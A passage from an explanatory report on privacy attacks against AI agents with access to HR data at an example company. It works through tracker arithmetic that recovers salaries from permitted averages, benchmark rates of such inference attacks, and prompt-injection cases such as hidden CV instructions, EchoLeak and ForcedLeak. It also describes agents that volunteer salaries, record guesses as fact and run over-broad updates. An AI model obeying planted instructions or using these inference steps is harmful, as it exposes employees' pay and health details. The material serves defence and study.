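The agent doesn't have to exclude Owen by name. If he joined the department in December, the November average might cover nine people and the December average ten, so anyone with both monthly reports could do the same subtraction.

Rounding helps only a little. If the tool rounds averages to the nearest 100, Owen's salary must lie between 89,050 and 90,950. Rounding to the nearest 1,000 widens the range to between 80,500 and 99,500, but questions about other groups that include him can narrow it again.

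### The tracker attack

Researchers studied this problem in the 1970s, in databases meant to publish statistics about groups while keeping individual records secret. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that minimum group sizes almost never protect such a database.

The rule they attacked was stricter than Tarnbrook's. If the database holds *n* people and the minimum group size is *k*, it answers only queries about groups of between *k* and *n* − *k* people. The upper limit is necessary because subtracting the total for everyone but one person from the total for everyone gives that person's salary.

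Denning and colleagues use the example of a table of 12 university employees with *k* = 2, so the database answers queries only about groups of 2 to 10. Dodd is the only female computer science professor. The five women in the table earn 90,000 in total, and the four who aren't computer science professors earn 75,000, so Dodd earns 15,000. They call the group of four Dodd's individual tracker. Owen's individual tracker is the group of his nine colleagues.

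A general tracker works for everybody in the database. It can be any group *T* with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members. To find the total for a group *C* that is too small to ask about, the attacker calculates:

total(*C*) = total(*C* or *T*) + total(*C* or not *T*) − total(everyone)

Every employee is either in *T* or outside it. The two groups on the right therefore count members of *C* twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for *C*. If the database doesn't return the total for everyone, the attacker adds the totals for *T* and for everyone outside it.

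Tarnbrook has 400 employees and a minimum of five, so its 60 warehouse staff can serve as the tracker. To find Hamid Sael's salary, the agent converts averages into totals:

- warehouse staff plus Hamid: 2,021,500
- everyone outside the warehouse, including Hamid: 14,960,000
- all 400 employees: 16,940,000

The first two add up to 16,981,500, which is 41,500 more than the third, so Hamid earns 41,500. Because `employees` lists everyone's department, the agent can use fewer queries per person. Once it has the totals for the warehouse and for everyone else, it adds each person to the group they don't belong to and sees how much the total rises. It could find all 400 salaries in 402 queries.

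Raising the minimum makes the tool less useful without stopping the attack. General trackers can exist until the minimum reaches a quarter of the database, which is 100 people at Tarnbrook. A variant with two nested groups works up to a third, or 133 people. With a minimum that high, managers could no longer get an average for the warehouse. Banning names from the conditions doesn't help much, because a few ordinary characteristics usually identify a person. Denning and colleagues cite a medical database in which ten characteristics identified 98% of the records.

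They conclude that a database can't both give exact statistics about arbitrary groups and keep individual records completely secret. An employer must therefore limit which groups can be queried or make the answers less exact.

### Permitted columns and patterns of absence

Users can work out some salaries without any averages. Fei, Yang and colleagues, whose benchmark tests column permissions, give the example of a user who may not read `salary` but may read `hourly_wage` and `hours_worked`. Suppose Tarnbrook lets managers read both columns to plan overtime. If Joan Birtles earns 14.50 an hour and works 1,950 hours a year, her annual pay is 28,275. Tarnbrook would have to restrict the combination of columns as it would a salary, and give managers only the labour cost of a whole team.

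Health information can leak by elimination. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a school database that must not reveal which students have a learning disability. A user asks for the names of all students, then for those with no disability, and compares the lists. At Tarnbrook, a list of warehouse staff cleared to drive a forklift would leak health information in the same way if the usual reason for refusing clearance is medical.

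Absence dates allow a less certain inference. Piotr can see when his staff were away but not why. If he asks his agent to look for patterns, it might find that one person missed a morning every three weeks from March to August, and suggest that the person was having chemotherapy. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives a similar example from shopping. A customer buys a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and his insurance claims show no heart condition, so an observer infers that he is worried about his heart.

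Unlike Owen's salary, these conclusions are guesses. The missed mornings could equally be for physiotherapy or a family court case. A wrong guess can still harm the employee if Piotr acts on it, and she can't correct it if she doesn't know about it. Tarnbrook can reduce the risk by giving Piotr the dates he needs for next month's rota instead of a year of history.

### What an agent changes

A manager could do all of this with a calculator, but 402 queries would take a person days and an agent only minutes. A manager who uses an agent also doesn't need to know that trackers exist.

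An agent can even reveal a salary that nobody asked for. If a manager asks, "Why is Design so expensive?", a diligent agent might test whether one person's pay explains the high average. It would run the two queries about Owen's department and report that the team leader earns 90,000. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that the more autonomous an agent is, the less of this work its user sees.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested both situations on six systems that answer questions about company databases. In one set of attacks, the user ran a series of queries that were each permitted and combined the answers. In the other, the user stated a goal and the agent planned the queries. Their example uses the same subtraction. It takes the total tax for all regions and subtracts the total without a region that has only one taxpayer, which leaves that person's tax.

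Each figure in the table is the share of 25 attempted attacks that succeeded. DB-GPT is an open-source agent that the researchers ran with four models.

| System | User plans the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
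| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 4% |

The attacks usually failed, but an attacker can keep trying. They succeeded much less often against three of the models when the agent had to plan the queries. Those models may have recognized the stated goal as improper, or they may have planned badly. Wang and colleagues count any unauthorised effect as a success, so the table doesn't show how often an attack revealed an exact protected value. They tested the two commercial products in May 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

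Liu and colleagues tested whether models can detect such attacks. Their benchmark has 540 conversations. For each one, a model receives the database schema, a privacy rule, the earlier questions and queries, and a new question, and must decide whether answering would break the rule. They also trained a small Llama 3 model for the task.

| Correct decisions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Trained Llama 3 (8B) |
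|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for protected data | 86.7% | 86.7% | 97.8% |
| Elimination, as with the two student lists | 92.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Arithmetic on totals and averages | 50.0% | 46.7% | 80.0% |
| Harmless conversation | 90.7% | 88.3% | 84.3% |

The two large models recognized attacks by elimination about as well as direct requests, but missed about half of the attacks that used arithmetic. Training helped considerably, but the trained model also rejected more harmless conversations. Its training data came from the same generator as the test, and its overall accuracy fell from 84.6% on this benchmark to 64.4% on an older one. Even 80% is too low to protect salaries, and ordinary code can do the arithmetic without mistakes.

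### Pooling answers

Suppose Piotr asks for the average salary of all ten designers, and another manager asks for the average of the nine other than Owen. Neither conversation contains enough information to work out Owen's salary, but the two managers can calculate it by sharing their answers. Separate agents for payroll, travel and absence create the same risk, because each has access only to the questions it receives.

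Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios of this kind. In one, an attacker collects flight lists, payment methods and approvals from different agents to find out who flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. The researchers gave the attacker, a Qwen3-32B model, a correct plan, so the test measures whether the other agents stop an attack that would otherwise work. Each table cell gives the share of harmful inferences that failed, followed by the share of harmless tasks that succeeded.

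| Information the defending agents use | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own data | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations and their own query history | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Also one another's histories, with a vote on each query | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

In the first row, the figures for Qwen3-32B and Gemini add up to 100%, which means the attacker failed at harmful and harmless tasks equally often. These two models weren't distinguishing between the two kinds of task. Their own query histories hardly helped them, whereas GPT-5 used its history to block 92.1% of the harmful inferences.

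Pooled histories brought the weaker models close to that level. Part of the gain came from the voting rule, under which a single objection blocks the query. When a single Qwen3-32B agent voted several times without the other agents' histories, it blocked 97.1% of the harmful inferences but completed only 57.4% of the harmless tasks. Sharing histories therefore helped mainly by reducing refusals of reasonable requests. The drawback is that every agent can now see what the others have disclosed.

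### Checking the query history

Tarnbrook can build the history check into `average_pay`, where it covers every user and agent. Each answer gives an equation about the salaries of the people in the group. Before answering, the software checks whether the new equation, combined with all the earlier ones, would determine anyone's salary. After giving the average for ten designers, it would refuse to give the average for nine of them. The check uses only the membership of each group, not the salaries, so a refusal reveals nothing about pay.

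Ordinary access control does not do this. *Secure Databases* (1979) observed that even mechanisms that follow data from one place to another keep no record of what users have already learned, and therefore considered them the wrong tool for the problem. Lahjouji and Colaco partly disagree, and recommend information-flow control as the one mechanism that covers leakage by combination. It can stop an agent from sending pay averages to the wrong place. But a label such as "pay average" is the same for a group of ten and a group of nine, so by itself it wouldn't prevent the subtraction.

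A history check makes the answers depend on who asks first. If one manager has already asked about the nine designers, nobody can get the department's average, however good the reason. The history also has to cover changes in staff, or comparing the averages before and after Owen arrives in December will reveal his pay. It can't include what people know from elsewhere. If four members of a group of five tell one another their salaries, they can work out the fifth from the group's average.

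A simpler rule limits how many people any two queried groups may have in common. If the limit is two, an attacker who wants to work out Owen's salary from the group of ten must use other answers to cancel out his nine colleagues. Each answer can cancel at most two, so the attacker needs at least five more, which an agent can collect in seconds. The rule also blocks normal work, because a manager who has the average for Design can't then ask for the average of the whole company.

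### Fixed tables

Tarnbrook could stop answering questions about arbitrary groups. Every January, Greta would publish one table of average salaries by department, combining any department that is too small with a neighbouring one. The managers' agents would read this table and lose access to `average_pay`.

Denning and colleagues mention this approach, which divides the database into blocks and allows only queries about whole blocks. Since every employee belongs to exactly one block, adding and subtracting the answers can never isolate one person, only a block. This holds only if the table uses a single set of blocks. If Greta also published averages by job grade and by site, someone could use the overlaps to single people out again.

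If one person joins a department between two editions of a table, a reader can work out that person's salary by comparing them. Greta can leave the old figure in place until several people have joined or left, and check that the changes don't expose any one person's salary.

Managers can no longer ask new questions, such as what designers with more than five years' service earn, but they can usually plan budgets without doing so. Pay transparency law may also require some averages, in which case Greta should plan them together with the table.

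### Differential privacy

Differential privacy allows questions about any group but adds random noise to the answers. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible answers,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the answer, and a smaller ε means more privacy. When everyone knows the size of the group, the two databases being compared contain the same people and differ in one person's salary.

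Suppose a colleague thinks Owen is equally likely to earn 60,000 or 90,000. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so one answer can raise the colleague's confidence in the right figure from 50% to at most 73%.

The noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a scale *b* equal to the average size of the error. The scale depends on the most that one person's record can change the answer. If salaries run from 0 to a cap of 200,000, one person can change the average of *n* people by at most 200,000 ÷ *n*, so

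*b* = 200,000 ÷ (*n* × ε)

For ten people and ε = 1, this gives 20,000. For a thousand people it gives 200.

| Group size | Scale, one question at ε = 1 | Error that one answer in 20 exceeds | Scale if ten questions share ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| 60 | 3,333 | 10,000 | 33,333 |
| 400 | 500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 600 | 2,000 |

The noise prevents the agent from working out Owen's salary by subtraction. To turn the averages into totals, the agent multiplies one answer by ten and the other by nine, which also multiplies the noise. Its estimate of Owen's salary then has a standard deviation of 400,000, more than four times what he earns. The same happens with a group of a thousand, because multiplying the average by a thousand also multiplies its small error of 200 to 200,000.

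The average for Design is just as useless to an honest manager, who might receive 47,000 or 110,000 instead of 72,000. Tarnbrook could reduce the noise with tighter salary limits. If the published pay band for designers runs from 30,000 to 110,000, the range is 80,000 and the noise scale falls to 8,000. The limits have to come from public information, because using the highest salary in the table as a limit would reveal somebody's pay.

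An employer could also start from the accuracy it needs and accept whatever privacy remains. Lahjouji and Colaco consider this approach natural when an important decision depends on the answer. For Design, an average error of 2,000 requires ε = 10. One answer can then shift the odds between two possible salaries by a factor of about 22,000, which leaves hardly any protection.

Counts need much less noise than salaries because one person can change a count by only 1. Liu and colleagues applied differential privacy to query results from an existing benchmark and measured an average error of 10.08 at ε = 0.1 and 1.04 at ε = 1, close to what the formula predicts for counts. They gave the method an accuracy score of zero because they required exact matches, which is a poor way to judge answers that are deliberately inexact.

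### Keeping a privacy budget

Privacy losses add up across answers about the same people, so ten answers at ε = 1 each can bring the total ε to as much as 10. An agent that asks one question 100 times can average the replies to make the error about ten times smaller. To prevent this, the employer sets a total privacy budget and divides it among the questions, as in the last column of the table. Losses don't add up across questions about separate groups. If an agent gets an average for the warehouse and another for Design, each at ε = 1, the total for any single employee is still only 1.

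A fixed privacy budget is hard to combine with an agent that decides how many queries to run. A request to "compare pay across departments" might take 3 queries or 30, and the manager can't tell in advance. Noise can make the problem worse, because an agent that receives an average salary of −5,000 will probably assume an error and try again, which uses as much of the budget as the first attempt.

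*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) deals with this by fixing the number of private calls in advance. Every call counts toward the limit, including retries and empty results, and the software stops when it reaches the limit. In the paper's example, the software prepares four candidate prompts, with up to eight attempts at each. At ε = 0.025 per attempt, the total ε for this step is at most 32 × 0.025 = 0.8. The limit makes the privacy loss predictable, but an agent may run out of calls before it has finished.

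The budget has to cover everything anyone learns about Owen's pay through any agent, because a manager can get around a per-session limit by starting a new session, and colleagues can pool their answers. All agents then share it, and one curious manager could use up the year's budget by February. The software can return a stored answer to a repeated question without using more of the budget, as long as the salaries haven't changed. It also has to account for exact figures that reach the same managers another way, such as a payroll summary that Greta emails to them.

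Lahjouji and Colaco list accounting across a session as an open problem. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of document search with differential privacy, finds that researchers now try to protect a running service and not just single answers, but that their reporting of privacy budgets hasn't kept up. An employer considering such a product should therefore ask what period and which users the stated ε covers.

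Differential privacy could suit an employer with tens of thousands of staff, where the noise is small even after many questions. Most of Tarnbrook's departments are too small for it. Greta's yearly table gives managers exact averages, and nobody has to track a privacy budget. If a manager needs a figure that isn't in the table, Greta can decide whether to provide it.

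## Hostile instructions hidden in the data

The company can restrict the Tarnbrook login of a manager who works out a colleague's pay from averages, but Tarnbrook's agent also reads CVs from job applicants, who have no login. HR agents also read references, emails from former staff and support tickets. In prompt injection, one of these sources contains text that the model mistakes for instructions, and the model may act on it with the permissions of the employee it is working for.

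### How a document redirects an agent

Suppose an employee screening applications for a design job gives an agent a CV. She asks it to check the CV against the job requirements and, if the salary the applicant wants fits what the company's designers earn, to email him an interview invitation. The agent reads the CV, looks up the designers' pay and writes the email. But the CV also contains a passage asking the model to include the design department's salaries in its reply. If the model treats that passage as part of its task, it sends the salaries to the applicant.

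The model can make this mistake because it receives Greta's request and the CV as one stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how this stream may combine information from many sources. It has no fixed boundary between text the model should follow and text it should only read. Developers can mark the untrusted part, and training can teach the model to ignore commands inside it, but the model still has to interpret that part to do its job.

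The earlier controls don't stop the email. Greta may read the salaries, so row-level security returns them. A task policy would allow the agent to read the CV, read the designers' pay and email this applicant, since she asked for all three. The agent has become a confused deputy, using Greta's authority on behalf of someone outside the company. Surapani and colleagues therefore want software to check two separate records before every tool call, one of who delegated authority and one of where each piece of text came from. Greta authorized an email to the applicant, but the instruction to put salaries in it came from the applicant.

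Before language models were used to read CVs, some applicants pasted the job description in invisible type to raise their score with keyword-matching software, according to *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026). Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes a study in which at least 1% of 200,000 real CVs from a hiring platform contained hidden instructions meant to trick the screening system. The law firm Mintz (2026), describing what appears to be the same study, says that more than 90% of these cases planted false content, such as invented skills, and gave the model no commands. If both accounts are right, roughly 2,000 CVs contained hidden text and fewer than 200 of those included commands.

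These applicants wanted a better score. They could distort a hiring decision even if the agent had no access to confidential records, but stealing data requires an agent that can at least read those records.

### Private data, hostile text and a way out

The software developer Willison (2025) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Greta's task has all three. Without any one of them, the applicant can't obtain the salaries:

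- If the agent can't read `compensation`, it has no salaries to reveal.
- If Greta types in the salary the applicant wants and the agent never opens the CV, the hidden passage doesn't reach the model.
- If the agent can only show Greta a draft, she can delete the salaries before sending it.

The route by which data can leave is the hardest to identify, because an agent can send data without an email tool. A web address can contain data, and requesting that address sends the data to whoever runs the site. Displaying an image from the web causes such a request. Willison (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. Although only the user received these messages, they could contain images from outside sites, so opening a message could send data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files.

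Relying on a model to resist hostile text is risky. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. This shows that a persistent attacker could still beat a recent frontier model, although "consistently" is not a success rate and GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) also notes that attackers who adapt can bypass defences tuned to fixed patterns.

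Even a low success rate gives little protection when anyone can apply for a job. If each hostile CV has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of *n* works is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 CVs this is 63%, and for 300 it is 95%.

### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

Researchers have shown all three conditions in widely used products. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it named EchoLeak. An outsider could make Copilot leak data by sending one email. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the recipient didn't have to do anything in particular.

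According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could reach anything in the model's input, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the company's Microsoft systems. For a payroll officer, this could include a pay-review spreadsheet or correspondence about a dismissal. The attacker didn't need to break the access rules, because Copilot had fetched the data with the employee's own permissions. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls the technique an "LLM scope violation". The United Nations University explains the term as outside text manipulating the AI into accessing privileged data and sending it out.

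Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, Information Security Buzz reports. The public record, CVE-2025-32711, was published on 11 June and lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Aim Labs reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Its report is more credible because Aim Labs sells protection against such attacks and would gain from a more alarming account, but the assurance still comes from Microsoft.

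The second case, ForcedLeak, involved Agentforce, a Salesforce product for building agents that work with customer records. Noma Security reported it on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker could enter hostile text in a public web form for potential customers. Salesforce stored the text as an ordinary record, and it had no effect until an employee asked the agent about that record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* lists customers' contact details, sales plans and internal communications among the data an attacker could reach, and gives the severity as 9.4.

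Salesforce already let its pages connect only to approved web domains, but the registration for one of those domains had expired, so an attacker could have bought it cheaply and used it to receive the data. Salesforce recovered the domain and blocked agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The block's main strength is that it doesn't depend on the model recognizing hostile text, but somebody has to keep the list of trusted addresses up to date.

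It isn't publicly known whether anyone used ForcedLeak to steal real data. In a statement to Infosecurity Magazine, Salesforce acknowledged the flaw and described the patches but didn't mention theft. In August 2025, before the flaw became public, the company also began requiring human confirmation for more agent actions, including password resets and changes to customers' contact details. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* gives prompt injection as the reason but doesn't mention ForcedLeak.

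A job application form works much like the sales form, although neither product is an HR system. A stranger fills in the form, the company stores the text, and an employee later asks an agent to summarize it.

### Cases from 2026

Capsule Security found flaws in Agentforce and in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, that could again be exploited through public forms. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records Microsoft's flaw as CVE-2026-21520. Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes the flaws as exploited in practice. It credits Capsule with discovering them, so "exploited" may refer only to the researchers' own demonstrations.

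In June the security company Varonis described another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which required the victim to click a link. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the attack could reach emails, login codes, meeting details and private files. The hostile instruction was in the link, so screening incoming documents wouldn't have found it. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes the report as a research demonstration.

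| Case | Way in | Data within reach | Known theft of real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Anything in Copilot's input | None, according to Microsoft |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Public sales form | Customer records, sales plans, internal messages | Salesforce's statement doesn't address it |
| Copilot Studio and Agentforce, 2026 | Public forms | Company data | Unclear |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Link that the user clicks | Emails, login codes, meetings, files | None reported; a research demonstration |

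There seems to be no public record so far of anyone using prompt injection to steal data from a dedicated HR system, but a company might not notice such a theft or might keep it quiet. Adversa AI's *Workday Illuminate Agent Security Risks* argues that Workday's agent meets the three conditions, since it takes in data from other companies' software and has access to employees' personal details. This is a security vendor's assessment of the design and doesn't demonstrate an attack.

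HR vendors treat the risk as real. In June, Workday (2026) announced Agent Passport, which tests agents for prompt injection and leaks of employee data before customers deploy them, and monitors them afterwards. Each test produces a signed record of who ran it and what it covered. The record covers only the attacks that the testers tried, so customers have reason to read it closely.

### Two labels on a CV

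Information-flow control (IFC) software attaches labels to data, carries them along as the agent works, and blocks any action that would send the data somewhere its labels forbid. It does this without detecting hostile text. Each label has two parts, which *Language-Based Agent Control* describes as who may observe the data and what sources influenced it.

The first part concerns confidentiality. In Greta's task, text is either ordinary or confidential. The second concerns integrity, which here means whether the text comes from a source that may direct the agent's actions, so it is either trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines two pieces of text, the result takes the stricter value of each part:

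(*C*₁, *I*₁) combined with (*C*₂, *I*₂) = (more confidential of *C*₁ and *C*₂, less trusted of *I*₁ and *I*₂)

According to *SPA* (2026), the 2025 system FIDES keeps a label like this for everything its planner, the model that chooses the next action, has read. FIDES compares each proposed tool call with that label and with the labels of the call's arguments. Tarnbrook labels the CV untrusted because an outsider wrote it, and labels the `compensation` table confidential. It requires text emailed to outside addresses to be both ordinary and trusted.

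| Step | Label of the new text | Label of everything the agent has read |
|---|---|---|
| Greta makes her request | Ordinary, trusted | Ordinary, trusted |
| The agent reads the CV | Ordinary, untrusted | Ordinary, untrusted |
| The agent reads the designers' pay | Confidential, trusted | Confidential, untrusted |
| The agent drafts an email | Confidential, untrusted | Confidential, untrusted |
| The agent tries to send it to the applicant | | Blocked |

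(A CV is personal data too. Tarnbrook can treat it as ordinary here because the only outside recipient is the person who wrote it. A fuller system would list the permitted readers of each item.)

The email breaks both parts of the rule. The software blocks it whether or not the CV contains a hidden passage, however well disguised. It also blocks an honest invitation that doesn't mention pay, because the model has read the salaries and the software can't determine from the finished text what influenced it.

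Greta could read the draft and release it herself. Tarnbrook could also divide the work so that fewer emails need her approval. A model with no tools reads the CV and returns only the salary the applicant wants. Ordinary code checks that this is a number, compares it with the designers' pay and gives Greta a "yes" or "no". She then chooses between two fixed emails, an invitation and a rejection. A hostile passage in the CV could still falsify the number, but it couldn't change the wording of either email.

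Even a fixed email can reveal something. If the applicant asks for 75,000 and gets an invitation, he learns that 75,000 is within Tarnbrook's range. A choice between two emails reveals at most one bit of information, or one yes-or-no answer, and finding a masked salary took 17 such answers. Researchers use the term quantitative information flow for measuring how much a message reveals instead of treating any disclosure as total. Tarnbrook may reasonably accept revealing one bit to each applicant, since employers reveal that much whenever they negotiate pay.

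### CaMeL, FIDES and their successors

An established defence is to divide the work between models. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes Willison's dual-model pattern, in which a privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads that data but has no tools. CaMeL, published in 2025, adds control over where each value may go. It takes the sequence of actions from a trusted plan and, according to Lahjouji and Colaco, provably blocks data from leaving through unauthorized flows. Greta's request would determine that the agent reads a CV, checks the pay and sends an invitation. The CV could supply values for those steps but couldn't add another step.

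FIDES, from the same year, lets the planner keep choosing actions as it learns more, but restricts those actions according to the labels on the data it has read. It enforces its rules deterministically, so the same labels always produce the same decision. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover leaks through control flow, in which a program's choice of action reveals information. Suppose a program emails an applicant a fixed invitation only if Owen Pritchard earns more than 80,000. The invitation doesn't mention his salary, but an applicant who knows the condition and receives the invitation learns that he earns more than that.

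*The LLMbda Calculus* extends the labels to such choices. Its guarantee is probabilistic because language models give varying outputs. Roughly, changing a secret must not change the probability of anything an outsider can observe. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider learns from whether the program finishes.

Other successors change what the agent may do after reading hostile text. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets the model that reads untrusted data keep its tools, but stops it with an error if it tries to write somewhere its label forbids. FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, focuses on confidentiality, whereas most injection defences try to keep the agent on its assigned task. This matters for personnel data because an agent can follow Greta's plan exactly and still put a salary in the email. *SPA* applies IFC to agents that persist across queries.

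| Design | Main guarantee | Work that becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Data can't leave through flows the policy forbids | Tasks whose next step depends on what a document contains |
| FIDES | The software applies label rules to every tool call | Sending anything out after reading confidential or untrusted text |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | Also covers leaks through the program's choices, with a probabilistic guarantee | Any visible action that depends on a secret |
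| *Language-Based Agent Control* | Forbidden writes stop with an error | Finishing a task after such an error |

The last column is inferred from how each system works and doesn't measure how much each design limits or slows the agent. An agent can be proven not to leak data and still complete very few tasks, so an employer choosing between these designs would also need to see how they perform on the same HR tasks, including the share of tasks completed, the number of model calls, and how often the agent had to stop and ask somebody. For instance, separating the models requires at least one extra call for each document that the planner isn't allowed to read.

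### Which controls cover which leaks

In their June 2026 survey, Lahjouji and Colaco compare nine kinds of control with six kinds of leak. Many of the controls address an agent telling the wrong person something directly, but few address leaks that arise from a combination of steps or from conclusions someone can draw over a whole session. Information flow control (IFC) is the only control in their map that covers both, and they recommend it to any developer who can adopt just one advanced mechanism. They argue that IFC follows data as it moves, while access control checks only whether the agent may read it.

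The survey still treats access control as the primary control because it limits what can leak before anything goes wrong. It rates access control as mature and information flow control (IFC) as "emerging", meaning researchers have results with agents but the technique is still developing. No control in the survey deletes data that an agent has already written to its memory or a search index.

Their map is less relevant to prompt injection than it looks, because it assumes an honest but curious party, such as a service provider that follows the rules while trying to learn too much. An applicant who plants instructions is hostile. Lahjouji and Colaco discuss hostile text separately, and recommend IFC together with software that checks each action as it happens. This recommendation is sound for Greta's email, where one confidential table and one outside address make the rule easy to write, but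 weaker for the pay averages, where labels alone don't prevent the subtraction.

### Wrong labels and blocked work

Information flow control (IFC) depends on correct labels. Suppose Tarnbrook labels everything on its shared drive as trusted because only staff can save files there. If Hamid saves a CV to the recruitment folder on that drive, any hostile instructions its author hid in it are labelled as trusted too. Software should therefore label a file when it enters the company and keep that label on every copy.

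Hidden instructions are harder to guard against when an agent has memory. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that hostile text stored in memory can influence later sessions, long after the original document has gone. If the agent notes that an applicant "has special reporting instructions" and the note loses its label, the agent may treat it as Tarnbrook policy a week later. The label has to stay with the note for as long as the note exists.

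Labels that persist can also accumulate until every piece of data carries every label, which makes them useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. After Greta's agent had spent a morning reading CVs and checking payslips, all its data would be labelled confidential and untrusted, and the software would block every outgoing message. Greta would have to approve each one, and would probably start doing so by habit. Starting a new session for each applicant keeps the labels meaningful and the applicants' details separate.

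Another difficulty is how much text each label should cover. An email to Greta might contain Hamid's comments above a forwarded message from an applicant. A single label for the whole email would make Hamid's comments untrusted, while separate labels require software to find where the forwarded message begins. Once the model has read both parts, it is hard to tell which one influenced a particular sentence in its answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions softer labels that estimate how much each source contributed. These would block less legitimate work, but a rule based on an estimate gives weaker assurance than one that always applies.

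Some harmful data flows comply with every label. When the agent told Ines Falk about Joan Birtles's counselling, the message stayed inside Tarnbrook, so a rule about outside addresses wouldn't have stopped it. Tarnbrook would have needed a label that excluded Ines, and nobody had thought to put one on a handover note. Labels also don't stop an invented qualification in a CV from raising an applicant's ranking, which can happen without any data leaving the company. By Mintz's account, most of the hidden text in real CVs is of this kind.

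*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends adding IFC on top of least-privilege access. For ordinary screening, Tarnbrook can get most of the benefit from permissions alone. Hamid's agent can read one CV at a time, with no access to `compensation`, no memory and no way to contact anyone outside. A planted instruction could then do little more than distort its assessment of that applicant, which Hamid can check by reading the CV himself.

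## Write access to personnel records

A changed salary, unlike a distorted assessment of a CV, may go unchecked until payday. A wrong entry can also do harm long after the conversation has ended, because payroll and tax software use it without checking where it came from.

Tarnbrook has so far barred its agent from the bank account column. Suppose it now lets Greta Lund's agent update every column of `compensation` and `absence`, so that she can ask for changes in plain language.

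### Four wrong entries

Tarnbrook employs two people called Maria Costa, one in the warehouse and one in Design. Greta types, "Raise Maria Costa's salary to 33,000," meaning the one in the warehouse. The agent writes:

```sql
UPDATE compensation
SET salary = 33000
WHERE employee_id IN
  (SELECT employee_id FROM employees
   WHERE name = 'Maria Costa');
```

This update changes both salaries, and the designer's falls from 68,000 to 33,000. If the model had written `=` instead of `IN`, PostgreSQL would have stopped with an error, because the inner query finds two employees. But if the agent looks up the name first and picks the designer, its update is valid and changes one row, so PostgreSQL runs it without an error.

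Greta then asks for a 3% raise for the 60 warehouse staff. The model leaves out the row condition:

```sql
UPDATE compensation SET salary = salary * 1.03;
```

All 400 salaries go up, so the raise costs 508,200 a year instead of 59,400. If the agent loses its connection before receiving confirmation and runs the update again, everyone's raise becomes 6.09%.

An agent can also store a guess as a fact. Greta asks it to fill in the missing reasons in `absence` before the annual report. One of Joan Birtles's Thursday absences has no reason recorded, and the agent has read that she has counselling on Thursdays, so it enters "counselling". She was actually at home with a burst pipe. The table doesn't record who supplied each reason, so the guess looks like something Joan reported. She may have a legal right to have it corrected, but she would first have to find out about it.

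The fourth wrong entry is fraudulent. Someone sends payroll an email signed "Joan" asking it to use a new bank account. The agent updates the number, and Joan's December pay goes to a stranger. Unlike in the CV attack, the sender doesn't need to hide any instructions, because changing bank details on request is part of the agent's job.

### What a backup can't restore

Suppose Tarnbrook runs its payroll on 18 December and Greta notices the company-wide raise on 5 January. By then the bank has paid 340 people too much, at a cost of 37,400 for the month. Tarnbrook has also reported the wrong earnings to the tax office and paid the wrong pension contributions. If managers have used the new salaries to set bonuses, those bonuses are wrong too.

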